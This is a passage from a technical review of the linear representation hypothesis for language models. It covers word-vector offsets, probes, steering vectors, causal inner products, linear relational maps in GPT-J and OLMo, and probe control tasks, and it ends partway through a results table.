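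### A name and its spread

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is older than its present meaning. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found three earlier uses, all unrelated to neural networks' activations:

- In 1976 Pitz and colleagues used it for the idea that people encode samples of numbers along a mental number line.
- In 2001 Zentall used it in a discussion of how animals place stimuli in a linear order.
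- In 2007 González and colleagues wrote of a "non-linear representation hypothesis" in a study that classified farms from satellite images, where no straight boundary separated the classes.

The search found no further uses of the phrase until 2022, when it appeared in two papers. It appeared in 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025 as of December. Of the 612 papers in total, 97% are from 2024 and 2025.

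Lee and colleagues say that the paper by Elhage and colleagues triggered this increase. It did popularise the term, but the timing suggests that other factors contributed. The number of papers grew most sharply in 2024, from 11 to 149. Park, Choe and Veitch published a paper with the phrase in its title that year, and research on language models was also expanding quickly. The counts would also miss work that used the idea without the name, such as the arithmetic on faces and Goh's post.

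In his December 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He had set out to learn whether it was true but soon turned to what it meant, because researchers were using the term in at least three senses, which correspond to the offset, probe and steering meanings. He saw no obvious reason why the three should be connected.

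Park, Choe and Veitch unified the three notions of linear representation for the last layer of a model, starting from the offsets between word vectors. They treated a concept as something that can vary on its own, and used pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to pick it out. Their work therefore relied on the word-vector idea in a way that the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues did not. The 2013 result influenced how researchers later defined the hypothesis more than it influenced the 2022 paper's case for it.

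As the example spread, it also came to seem more exact than it was. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* uses word2vec to introduce linear structure in the starting vectors of a language model. It reports that the average offset between countries and their capitals explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. It adds that real word2vec should come closer to 100%.

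Measurements of real word vectors do not support that expectation. Arora and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between offsets and their best-fitting direction, which is only about 26% when squared. If the 18.58% is also a squared cosine, as the post's remarks about cosine similarity suggest, the language model's figure was not much lower. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and different sets of relations.

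The wording of the claim also became broader. Elhage and colleagues expected linearity to be widespread but allowed that networks could build nonlinear codes. Lee and colleagues summarise their definition as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". This wording doesn't specify how many features are represented this way, so later researchers had to separate the strong form of the claim from the weak one.

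Many researchers now assume the hypothesis instead of testing it. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list 38 papers that rely on it to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a steering vector, 11 that report supporting examples, and six that report counterexamples. A few papers appear in more than one group, and the survey covers only a selection of the literature. Lee and colleagues warn that methods justified this way often rest on evidence about a different layer or feature from the one under study.

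## Whether the mathematics of word vectors carries over to transformers

Skip-gram scores words with dot products, so two pairs of words with the same ratio of probabilities also have the same offset between their vectors. That proof does not extend to a transformer, which computes its activations through dozens of partly nonlinear layers. But a transformer also scores words with dot products in its last step, and most of the theory about linear representations in transformers starts there.

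### What the last step guarantees

Let h(x) be the final activation of a transformer that has read the text x, and let u(y) be the unembedding vector of the token y. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(u(y) · h(x)) / Σ exp(u(z) · h(x)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. This is the skip-gram formula with a whole text in place of a single word. When we compare two tokens, the sum cancels:

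log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x) · [u(queen) − u(king)].

If we add a fixed vector d to the final activation, these log-odds change by d · [u(queen) − u(king)], whatever the text was. If this dot product is 2, for example, the odds of "queen" against "king" are multiplied by 7.4.

The same algebra holds for a random d and for an untrained model, so it is not evidence that a model represents gender as a direction. A gender direction would also have to favour "woman" over "man" and "actress" over "actor", without affecting unrelated choices, such as the choice between "king" and "King". This requires the differences between unembedding vectors to point in roughly the same direction for many such pairs.

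The ratio argument from word vectors gives a condition for this. Suppose that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are always k times the log-odds of "woman" against "man". Then for every text x

h(x) · [u(queen) − u(king) − k(u(woman) − u(man))] = 0.

As with skip-gram, the two differences are therefore parallel if the final activations span the whole space. Real text can satisfy the condition only roughly, since "queen" is also a chess piece. The result for shallow models thus gives some reason to expect approximately parallel differences between a transformer's unembedding vectors, but no reason to expect anything similar in its earlier layers.

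### One framework for offsets, probes and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this last step to connect the offset, probe and steering meanings of "linear" for concepts defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

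A concept has a linear representation among the unembedding vectors if the difference between the vectors in every pair is a positive multiple of a single vector g. The dot product h(x) · g is then proportional to the log-odds for each pair, so g works as a linear probe, which Park and colleagues regard as ideal. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on examples could learn to use gender as a clue to the language, but g would not include that correlation.

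Steering requires another vector, s, which we add to the activation. It should raise the log-odds for the chosen concept without changing those for any separable concept, so its dot product must be positive with g and zero with the vectors of the separable concepts. Suppose the vector for "female" is g = (1, 0) and the vector for "French" is f = (1, 1). Adding g to an activation raises the log-odds of both a female word and a French word by 1. Adding s = (1, −1) raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 and leaves those of a French word unchanged.

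The vectors s and g differ here, but a change of coordinates can make them equal. As with word vectors, the model's predictions stay the same if we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse. If A changes each unembedding vector from (a, b) to (a − b, b), each activation changes from (a, b) to (a, a + b). The vector for "female" is still (1, 0) and the vector for "French" becomes (0, 1), so the two concepts are now at right angles. The steering vector for gender becomes (1, 0), which is the same as the probe for gender.

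Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if all separable concepts are orthogonal under it, and they prove that such an inner product turns each concept's probe into its steering vector. The proof assumes that for every concept, there are other concepts, all separable from it, whose vectors form a basis for the space when combined with its own, which would take 4,096 concepts in total for the model they tested.

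Nobody has a list of that many concepts, so they estimate the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that if we pick a token at random, learning that it is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and take the simplest option:

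⟨g, f⟩ = g · C⁻¹f,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The calculation is equivalent to "whitening" the space, which means rescaling it until the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

### The experiments on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the framework on the smallest version of Meta's language model Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitals, and four pairs of languages. Most came from the BATS analogy benchmark. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences of all word pairs except one, then measured how far the held-out pair's difference pointed along that average. For 26 of the concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random pairs of tokens did. The exception was the relation between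 things and their parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

These are the most informative of their results, though the samples are small. Both words in a pair must be single tokens, which rules out words such as "princess" that the model splits in two. That left 11 pairs for gender and only four for pronouns and their possessives. Random pairs are also an easier comparison than the shuffled pairs Fournier and colleagues used for word vectors, because random pairs do not control for how whole classes of words are arranged.

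Park and colleagues tested the vectors as probes by checking whether the direction from French to Spanish separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia. It did, while the gender direction did not. This result adds little to the evidence for a shared direction. By the log-odds formula, the dot product of an activation with the average difference between the paired words' vectors is the average log-odds of the Spanish words against their French translations. Any model that assigns higher probability to Spanish words in Spanish text should pass this test, even if the differences for individual pairs are far from parallel.

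The steering experiment used 15 texts, such as "Long live the", after which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king", without affecting the relative likelihood of "king" and "King". At the strongest setting, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The last three suggest that the vector captures more than the difference between two royal titles. But the change in log-odds is the same after every text, so the 15 texts give only one independent measurement of that change.

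### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Most of the 27 concept vectors were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. But two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

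*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raised this objection mainly against a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which extended the framework to categories. Park, Choe and colleagues reasoned that making an animal word more likely should not favour mammals over birds, so the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". They also argued that the members of a simple category should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. They reported both patterns in Gemma, a language model from Google, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

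Golechha and colleagues call these findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They found that categories made of random words also formed simplices. After whitening, random, untrained unembedding vectors showed the same orthogonality as the trained ones.

Lee and colleagues point out that a control with random vectors has to be chosen carefully. If the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to "animal", one possible control replaces "animal" with a random vector r and tests whether mammal − r is orthogonal to r. The dot product (mammal − r) · r equals mammal · r minus the squared length of r. The first term is close to zero, so the total is always clearly negative. Since the control fails the orthogonality test for every r, its failure is not evidence for a hierarchy.

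The objection also applies to the steering experiment. The effect of one concept's steering vector on another concept's log-odds is proportional to the causal inner product of the two concept vectors, which would also be small for random vectors. The steering vector for gender has little effect on capitalization, but this does not show that training made the two concepts independent.

Some concepts were clearly not orthogonal, such as different verb forms and translations between different pairs of languages. Shared words could produce part of this apparent semantic structure. For example, the offsets from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepting" both start at the same vector. Even if all three word vectors were random and equally long, the cosine between the two offsets would be about 0.5.

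However, random vectors cannot explain the results for held-out pairs, because the difference between two random vectors has no tendency to line up with the average difference of other pairs. The evidence that word pairs share a direction therefore still holds, but the evidence that separate concepts have specially arranged directions is much weaker. The orthogonality can still be useful to a model. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use random, nearly orthogonal vectors to prove that a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons.

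### Why training might make the differences parallel

Park and colleagues explain what would follow if the differences were parallel, but not why they should be. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons, using a simplified model of language in which each word is a list of yes-or-no concepts. A text settles some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender, so a language model has to assign probabilities to both "king" and "queen".

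One reason to expect parallel offsets in transformers resembles the ratio argument for word vectors. If a concept has the same log-odds after every text that leaves it open, whatever the other concepts are, then its offsets are parallel, at least within the space spanned by the activations for those texts. This holds if all concepts are independent, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding condition for real language.

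Their other reason concerns texts that do settle a concept. After a text that calls for a royal word, "man" should have a probability of zero relative to "king". If w₁ is the activation for such a text and Δ = u(king) − u(man), that ratio is exp(−w₁ · Δ), which gets closer to zero as the dot product grows but never reaches it. Likewise, after a text that rules out royalty, with activation w₀, the ratio of "king" to "man" is exp(w₀ · Δ). Training tries to reduce the sum

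exp(−w₁ · Δ) + exp(w₀ · Δ).

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes Δ in the direction that reduces this sum fastest. Each step adds a multiple of w₁ and subtracts a multiple of w₀. The offset from "woman" to "queen" is also updated with multiples of these two vectors. Since the sum never reaches zero, the offsets keep growing, and their different starting points matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that the offsets converge to the same direction as training continues. If the activations are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between the two activations converges to that direction too.

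This argument adds to the theory of word vectors because it does not require matching ratios in the training text. But the proof covers only part of the training problem, in which two texts each settle a single concept. A real model must predict words after a vast number of texts that settle different combinations of concepts, and the resulting updates can pull an offset in other directions.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated the fuller version of their model, with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. Cosines between word offsets for the same concept averaged between 0.97 and 1.00. In Llama 2, they compared the average difference between translated sentences with the directions for word pairs. The sentence difference for French and Spanish was most similar to directions for related concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They attribute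 the lower cosines to the complexity of natural language and to the possibility that some concepts need more than one dimension.

### What a final activation encodes

Identifiability theory studies when a model trained on observed data must recover the hidden variables that produced it, up to some harmless change such as a linear transformation. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) apply it to next-token prediction in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that discrete hidden concepts generate the text, but allow the concepts to depend on each other in any way. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they do not require every combination of concepts to produce a different word.

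Their argument also starts from log-odds. Each difference between two unembedding vectors gives one linear equation for the final activation. With as many independent differences as the activation has entries, we can solve these equations, so the activation is a linear function of the log-odds of a few thousand words. Liu and colleagues then replace the words with concepts:

h(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

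where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values c given the text, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

For a single concept with two values, the formula suggests that distance along the concept's direction measures how strongly the text implies the concept. If one text makes a female referent 90% likely and another makes it 99% likely, the log-odds are 2.2 and 4.6. The second text's activation should therefore lie farther along the gender direction, even though neither person is "more female".

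The approximation is good only if the text and the next word together almost determine the hidden concepts, and if the likely concepts change little from one reference word to another. The number of combinations is also a limitation. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, but the activation has only a few thousand entries. The matrix A must discard much of the information, so the formula alone does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover every concept.

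Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theory on several families of models, using the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. For each concept, they compared the average difference between paired representations with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same pairs. Each classifier pointed roughly along its own concept's difference and not along the others. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a few dozen random vectors in thousands of dimensions should give a similar result. Such vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a classifier that separates them into two labelled groups would point roughly along the average difference between the groups, and unrelated classifiers would be nearly orthogonal to each other.

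### Offsets and probes in different coordinates

Probes and offsets are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If every activation h becomes Ah, an offset v, which is the difference between two activations, becomes Av. A probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same reading, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse.

The offset v = (1, 1) and the probe w = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. Doubling the first entry of every activation and halving the second changes the offset to (2, 0.5) and the equivalent probe to (0.5, 2). Their dot product is still 2, so the probe responds to the offset exactly as before, but their cosine falls to 0.47.

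For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that evidence for a probe direction is not automatically evidence for an offset direction. Relating the two requires choosing an inner product, and even then the match between directions is preserved only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Researchers often skip the choice of inner product, for example when they calculate the cosine between a steering vector and a probe's weights, or add the weights to an activation as if they were an offset. The causal inner product is one explicit choice for the final layer.

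The freedom to change coordinates also depends on the part of the network. Inside an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, the model takes dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. In standard attention, one can transform all the queries and apply a compensating transformation to the keys without affecting the model's output. This can change the angles between keys, but it has no effect on the residual stream.

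Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training produces a specific set of weights, but they want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone generalises from them. Jiang and colleagues argue that training tends to align the two kinds of vector, which gives some reason to expect ordinary angles to be meaningful. The evidence is mixed. Under the ordinary dot product, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal in Llama 2 but not in Gemma, where Park and colleagues needed the causal inner product.

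### The layers before the last

All these theorems concern the final activation. Let m be an activation in a middle layer and F the rest of the network. The log-odds are then

F(m) · [u(queen) − u(king)].

Adding d to m changes F(m) to F(m + d). Because F is nonlinear, the effect usually depends on m, so a vector that makes "queen" more likely after one text may have a different effect after another. No theorem about the last step rules this out.

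Yet in experiments, the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment worked best in middle layers and got worse towards the end. Probes for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through the network. In a study of a 28-layer model, probes and steering for truthfulness, refusal and other features worked best at layer 15. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey came from final layers. Lee and colleagues consider the mismatch between theory and experiment an open problem.

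Part of the explanation may be that the two lines of research study different features. The theorems define concepts by their effect on the next word, while many probes look for properties of the whole input. The sentiment of a review may matter a great deal while the model processes the review but have little effect on whether the next word is "the" or "a". If so, keeping sentiment in an easily readable form in the last layer would do little to improve the prediction. This would be compatible with the theorems, but then they would not explain the results from middle layers.

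A separate argument does apply to those layers. Elhage and colleagues expected linear features partly because the next layer can read them in a single step. Lee and colleagues trace a similar idea, that networks favor information they can retrieve "cheaply", to Henighan and Olah (2023), and call it largely speculative.

The argument is most persuasive for features that many later layers use, because each of those layers benefits from the simple format. It is less persuasive for a feature that only one layer uses, or one that needs a nonlinear calculation anyway. It is also hard to test, because it does not predict how much accuracy or training time a network would lose by using another format. Since it concerns only how features are read, it gives a reason to expect linear probes to work well, but no reason to expect constant offsets.

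## Direct tests of offset arithmetic inside transformers

The theorems about transformers cover only the final activation, so they do not show whether the word-vector arithmetic from 2013 works in earlier layers. The most direct test is to repeat the analogies with activations in place of word vectors. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) did this with the smallest version of Llama 2. A word's activation depends on its context, so they put the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals, and recorded the activation at the word's last token. They then computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest activation was the one for "Beijing". This worked for 47% of the capital-city analogies.

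That is much lower than the 91% that skip-gram reached on common capitals, but the tests differ. Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the task instead of a whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier. They also seem to have allowed words from the question as answers, which makes it much harder. On some tasks, many of the wrong answers were words from the question.

### Arithmetic in part of the space

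Feucht and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information was interfering with the arithmetic. To predict text, a model has to represent that a boat is a vehicle, but also that "boat" starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Suppose that the first two entries of each activation encode meaning and the third encodes spelling:

- Greece (1, 0, 5)
- Athens (1, 1, 2)
- China (2, 0, 1)
- Beijing (2, 1, 4)

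Athens − Greece + China gives (2, 1, −2), and the nearest of the four activations is "China". Without the third entry, the result is (2, 1), which matches "Beijing" exactly.

In a real model, no single entry stands for spelling, so Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads to separate the two kinds of information. Each head multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix before adding the result at other positions, and this matrix determines what information the head can pass on. In earlier work, they had identified some heads that copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text and others that copy its exact tokens. They added up the matrices of the top 80 heads of one kind and multiplied every activation by the sum.

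Using the heads that copy meaning raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, about what Llama 2 achieves on the same questions after seeing five examples. Using the heads that copy tokens raised accuracy on pairs such as "code" and "coding" from about 30% to about 80%, as Feucht and colleagues report on the project's website. Either set of heads worked better than the sum of all the heads in the model for most tasks, the exceptions being adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

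Multiplying by a matrix can create a common offset only by removing or shrinking the differences between offsets. A matrix chosen to give good analogies could do this artificially, but these heads came from research on copying, which makes the improvement more convincing. The combined matrices do not remove any dimension completely, but accuracy stayed the same when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions.

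The results support the offset meaning of the linear representation hypothesis for some relations, but only within part of the activation space, and which part depends on the relation. Offset arithmetic worked for plural nouns with either set of heads, but for plural verbs only with the heads that copy tokens, perhaps because a verb's plural has more to do with agreement than with meaning. It failed for opposites, as expected of a relation that holds in both directions. It also failed for several relations that link many words to one, such as a word and its first letter.

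### When the model does the addition itself

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that GPT2-Medium, an older and much smaller model than Llama 2, sometimes adds offsets when it answers a question. Arithmetic on recorded activations does not show that a model does this. Each of GPT2-Medium's 24 layers contains attention heads and a feedforward network, which computes an update from the vector at one position alone.

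Merullo and colleagues scored the vocabulary after every layer, as if that layer were the last. They gave the model one example, the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top-scoring token was "Poland" before layer 19 and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. That layer's feedforward network made the change by adding a vector, o.

If o works like the offset from a country to its capital, it should also turn "China" into "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the pattern leads the model to predict "China". They replaced the output of every feedforward network from about layer 18 onwards with o. They also tested a vector that capitalises a word and another that puts a verb into the past tense, each taken from a single prompt.

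| Task | Correct answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The correct answer often moved up in the ranking without reaching the top. For world capitals, its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. Merullo and colleagues think the vector had no effect for so many countries because the model only weakly associated some less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals.

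A starting rank of about tenth also suggests a weaker explanation than a true offset. "Beijing" is already among the likelier words when the activation represents "China", presumably because the two are closely associated. A vector that made all capital cities more likely by the same amount could then move "Beijing" to the top without encoding how a particular country relates to its capital. The altered model's error on Armenia, for which it answered "Vienna", fits this explanation because Vienna is a capital, though the wrong one. The same doubt applies to the success of word vectors on capitals.

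If the capitalisation vector is an offset, subtracting it should have the opposite effect to adding it. Merullo and colleagues found that subtracting it changed the first letter to lower case. In a task that required a capitalised colour word, they removed the feedforward networks in the top third of the model, which lowered accuracy from 41% to 4.5%. Replacing those networks with the vector raised accuracy to 29.5%, and replacing them with the vector's negative reduced accuracy to zero.

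The mechanism has limits. Replacing the output of a single layer raised the rank of the right answer but did not bring it to the top. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, capitalisation still worked well, but the effects on capitals and the past tense were weaker. Words that the model splits into several tokens also caused errors. For example, "Purple" becomes "Pur" and "ple", so the vector would have to map "purple" to "Pur", a fragment that many other words share.

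GPT2-Medium also seems to use the mechanism mainly for relations that pair each word with exactly one other. For a person's nationality, a country's language and an animal's category, the word in the question never ranked first in the middle layers before the answer appeared, as "Poland" had. Plural nouns mostly lacked this pattern too, although each noun has one plural.

When the prompt already contains the answer, feedforward networks matter much less. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Accuracy on the colour task fell by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the answer, but only by 17% when it could copy the word unchanged. Addition by feedforward networks is therefore at most one of the ways these models answer questions about relations.

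Feucht and colleagues speculate that the vectors Merullo and colleagues found are the same as the offsets that appear after the activations pass through the meaning-copying heads. Both occur in the middle or later layers. However, the two experiments used different models, and nobody has compared the vectors directly.

### Linear maps from subject to object

A relation can be linear without having a constant offset. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one formula can replace the model's computation from a subject, such as a country, to an object, such as its capital:

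o ≈ W s + b.

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object, W is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. Each relation has its own W and b.

A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged, which gives o ≈ s + b. Any other W allows the difference between subject and object to vary. Suppose W doubles the first entry of a vector and sets the second to zero, and b is (0, 1). The subject (1, 3) maps to the object (2, 1), and the subject (2, 0) maps to (4, 1). The offsets are (1, −2) and (2, 1), which are at right angles to each other. Because this W ignores the second entry, (1, 7) also maps to (2, 1), so different subjects can share an object, which is impossible with a constant offset.

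This freedom could make the test too easy. If an activation has 4,096 entries, b contains 4,096 numbers and W contains nearly 17 million, which is more than enough to fit a few dozen examples perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this by deriving W from the model instead of fitting it to the answers. For each of eight example subjects, they calculated how strongly each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, and averaged the results. These averages underestimated how much o changes between subjects, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. The resulting maps predicted the model's answers better than a linear regression trained on eight examples.

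They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts the model already got right. A map is "faithful" for a new subject if it gives the same next token as the full model. In 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for more than 60% of subjects. The table shows some of the relations, with the number of different objects each has in the data.

| Relation | Possible objects | Faithfulness | Success of edits |
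|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to language | 14 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

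The 48% includes some easy cases. Six relations, such as the gender associated with an occupation, have only two or three possible answers, and all six scored above 60%. Of the other 40 relations with published scores, 16 (40%) scored above 60%. The test also compares only first tokens, which inflates the score for universities because many of their names start with "University".

The last column of the table shows how often editing s changed the model's answer as intended. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final activation for a guitarist, subtracted the one for Davis, and used an approximate inverse of W to calculate the matching change in s. They counted an edit as successful if "guitar" became the top prediction. For almost every relation, the success rate of the edits was higher than the faithfulness of the map. One reason could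 be that an edit depends only on differences between activations, so a constant error in b does not affect it. The edits show that the model uses the information W extracts from s, but a high success rate does not mean that Ws + b reproduces the model's answers.

The relation between countries and their languages is useful for comparing the two kinds of linearity. An exactly constant offset is impossible because several countries share a language, and Merullo and colleagues found no sign that GPT2-Medium uses addition for this relation. Yet the linear map was faithful for 88% of countries in GPT-J. Although these results come from different models, they show why a successful map is not evidence for an offset.

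Hernandez and colleagues also tried a constant offset, setting o ≈ s + b, and it did much worse than the full map. This does not rule out constant offsets within a layer, because s and o come from different layers. If those layers encode the same information in different coordinates, part of W may convert between the two coordinate systems. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all their activations for a question from one layer.

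The maps worked poorly when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the subject's starting vector instead of an activation from a later layer. Most of the information the maps use must therefore come from the model's early layers, which add facts about the subject to the residual stream. In word2vec, by contrast, the word vector already contains everything the arithmetic uses.

### Relations that are common in the training text

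A linear map works much better for capital cities than for company executives, and it is not obvious why, since both are facts about named things. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The researchers suggest that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear process when there are very many possible names.

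Merullo and other colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text, in what Lee and colleagues list as the only empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds. They counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation occurred together, and compared the counts with how well linear maps worked. Frequent relations such as country and capital had linear maps, while they found none for rare ones such as company and chief executive. The average success rate of edits was above 90% for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together at least this often:

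- GPT-J (6 billion parameters): 1,097 times
- OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters): 1,998 times
- OLMo-1B (1 billion parameters): 4,447 times

OLMo is a family of models with public training data. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many occurrences as the larger one for linear maps to form. These thresholds are not strict, since some relations below them also had linear maps. The connection between frequency and linear maps held throughout training.

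This is the closest link so far between the theory of word vectors and evidence from transformers, because both trace linear structure to how often words occur together. Relations that work well in word vectors also tend to work well in transformers. In Wikipedia, countries occur with their capitals much more often than with their currencies, and the offset method was far more accurate on capitals. In GPT-J, the linear map was also more faithful for capitals, although the gap was smaller (88% for capitals versus 58% for currencies).

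But Merullo and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two words of a pair occur together, whereas the ratio argument for word vectors depends only on how often each word occurs with words outside the pair. Their result is therefore compatible with the older theory, but the theory did not predict it.

The evidence that frequent co-occurrence produces linear maps is also correlational. Editing activations can show that a model uses a linear map, but not that frequent co-occurrence produced it. Models tend to know frequent relations well, and accuracy on a relation was strongly correlated with linearity. Frequent relations may also have fewer possible answers. Results from different stages of training help a little because they follow the same relations as their counts rise, but everything else the model has learned changes at the same time. Separating these causes would require training models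 on texts that differ only in how often particular subjects and objects occur together.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* gives a theoretical reason to expect frequency to matter. It analyzes a simplified model where activations have too few dimensions to keep everything, so next-token training preserves some directions over others. In the simplest case, a direction's priority is its frequency in the data multiplied by its usefulness for prediction. This would explain why frequency alone does not determine which relations are linear.

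Linearity may also depend more on how a model represents the subject than on the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the linear-map test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The maps matched the model's answers for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of fathers. They then tried to predict such differences without using the relation. For subjects of one type, such as countries, they calculated an average linear map from the neutral prompt "… is known for". They applied this map to each subject and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer when asked about the relation.

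Across 28 relations, these ranks correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own linear map. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's token is. The association also appeared in the other six models they tested. They conclude that a relation is linear largely because the subject's activation already contains the answer in a prominent form. On this account, the activation for "France" includes something like "Paris" before anyone asks about capitals, and W only has to pick it out. The relation would then be linear in the probe sense, but the offsets from countries to capitals would not need to be parallel.

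The prediction was least accurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Hardly anyone is "known for" the gender of their name, so the prediction for that relation was low, but its linear maps did better because they only had to choose between two answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse than predicted. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, with about one subject for each, so the low scores may come partly from the difficulty of choosing among hundreds of names, and not only from how the model stores the fact.

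## What linear probes found and what they can show

Linear probes test a weaker property than offset arithmetic does, since a probe can work even when offsets are not parallel. Researchers train the probe on one layer's activations for labelled inputs, without changing the network, and then test it on held-out inputs.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. For an activation h, their probe computes

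softmax(W h + b),

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They had two reasons for choosing a linear probe. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe shows how ready an earlier layer's output is for that last step. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end of the network. Later layers cannot add information about the image, but they can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

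High probe accuracy does not always reflect something the network learned. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 8% on the raw pixels and 2% on layers with random, untrained weights. A linear classifier can also fit any labelling of d + 1 examples when activations have d entries, unless the examples happen to lie in a smaller subspace. With 4,096 entries, it can fit even random labels on 4,097 sentences, so only accuracy on new examples counts as evidence.

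### Probes on arbitrary labels

Even new examples can mislead if they contain words from the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which was the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

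| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
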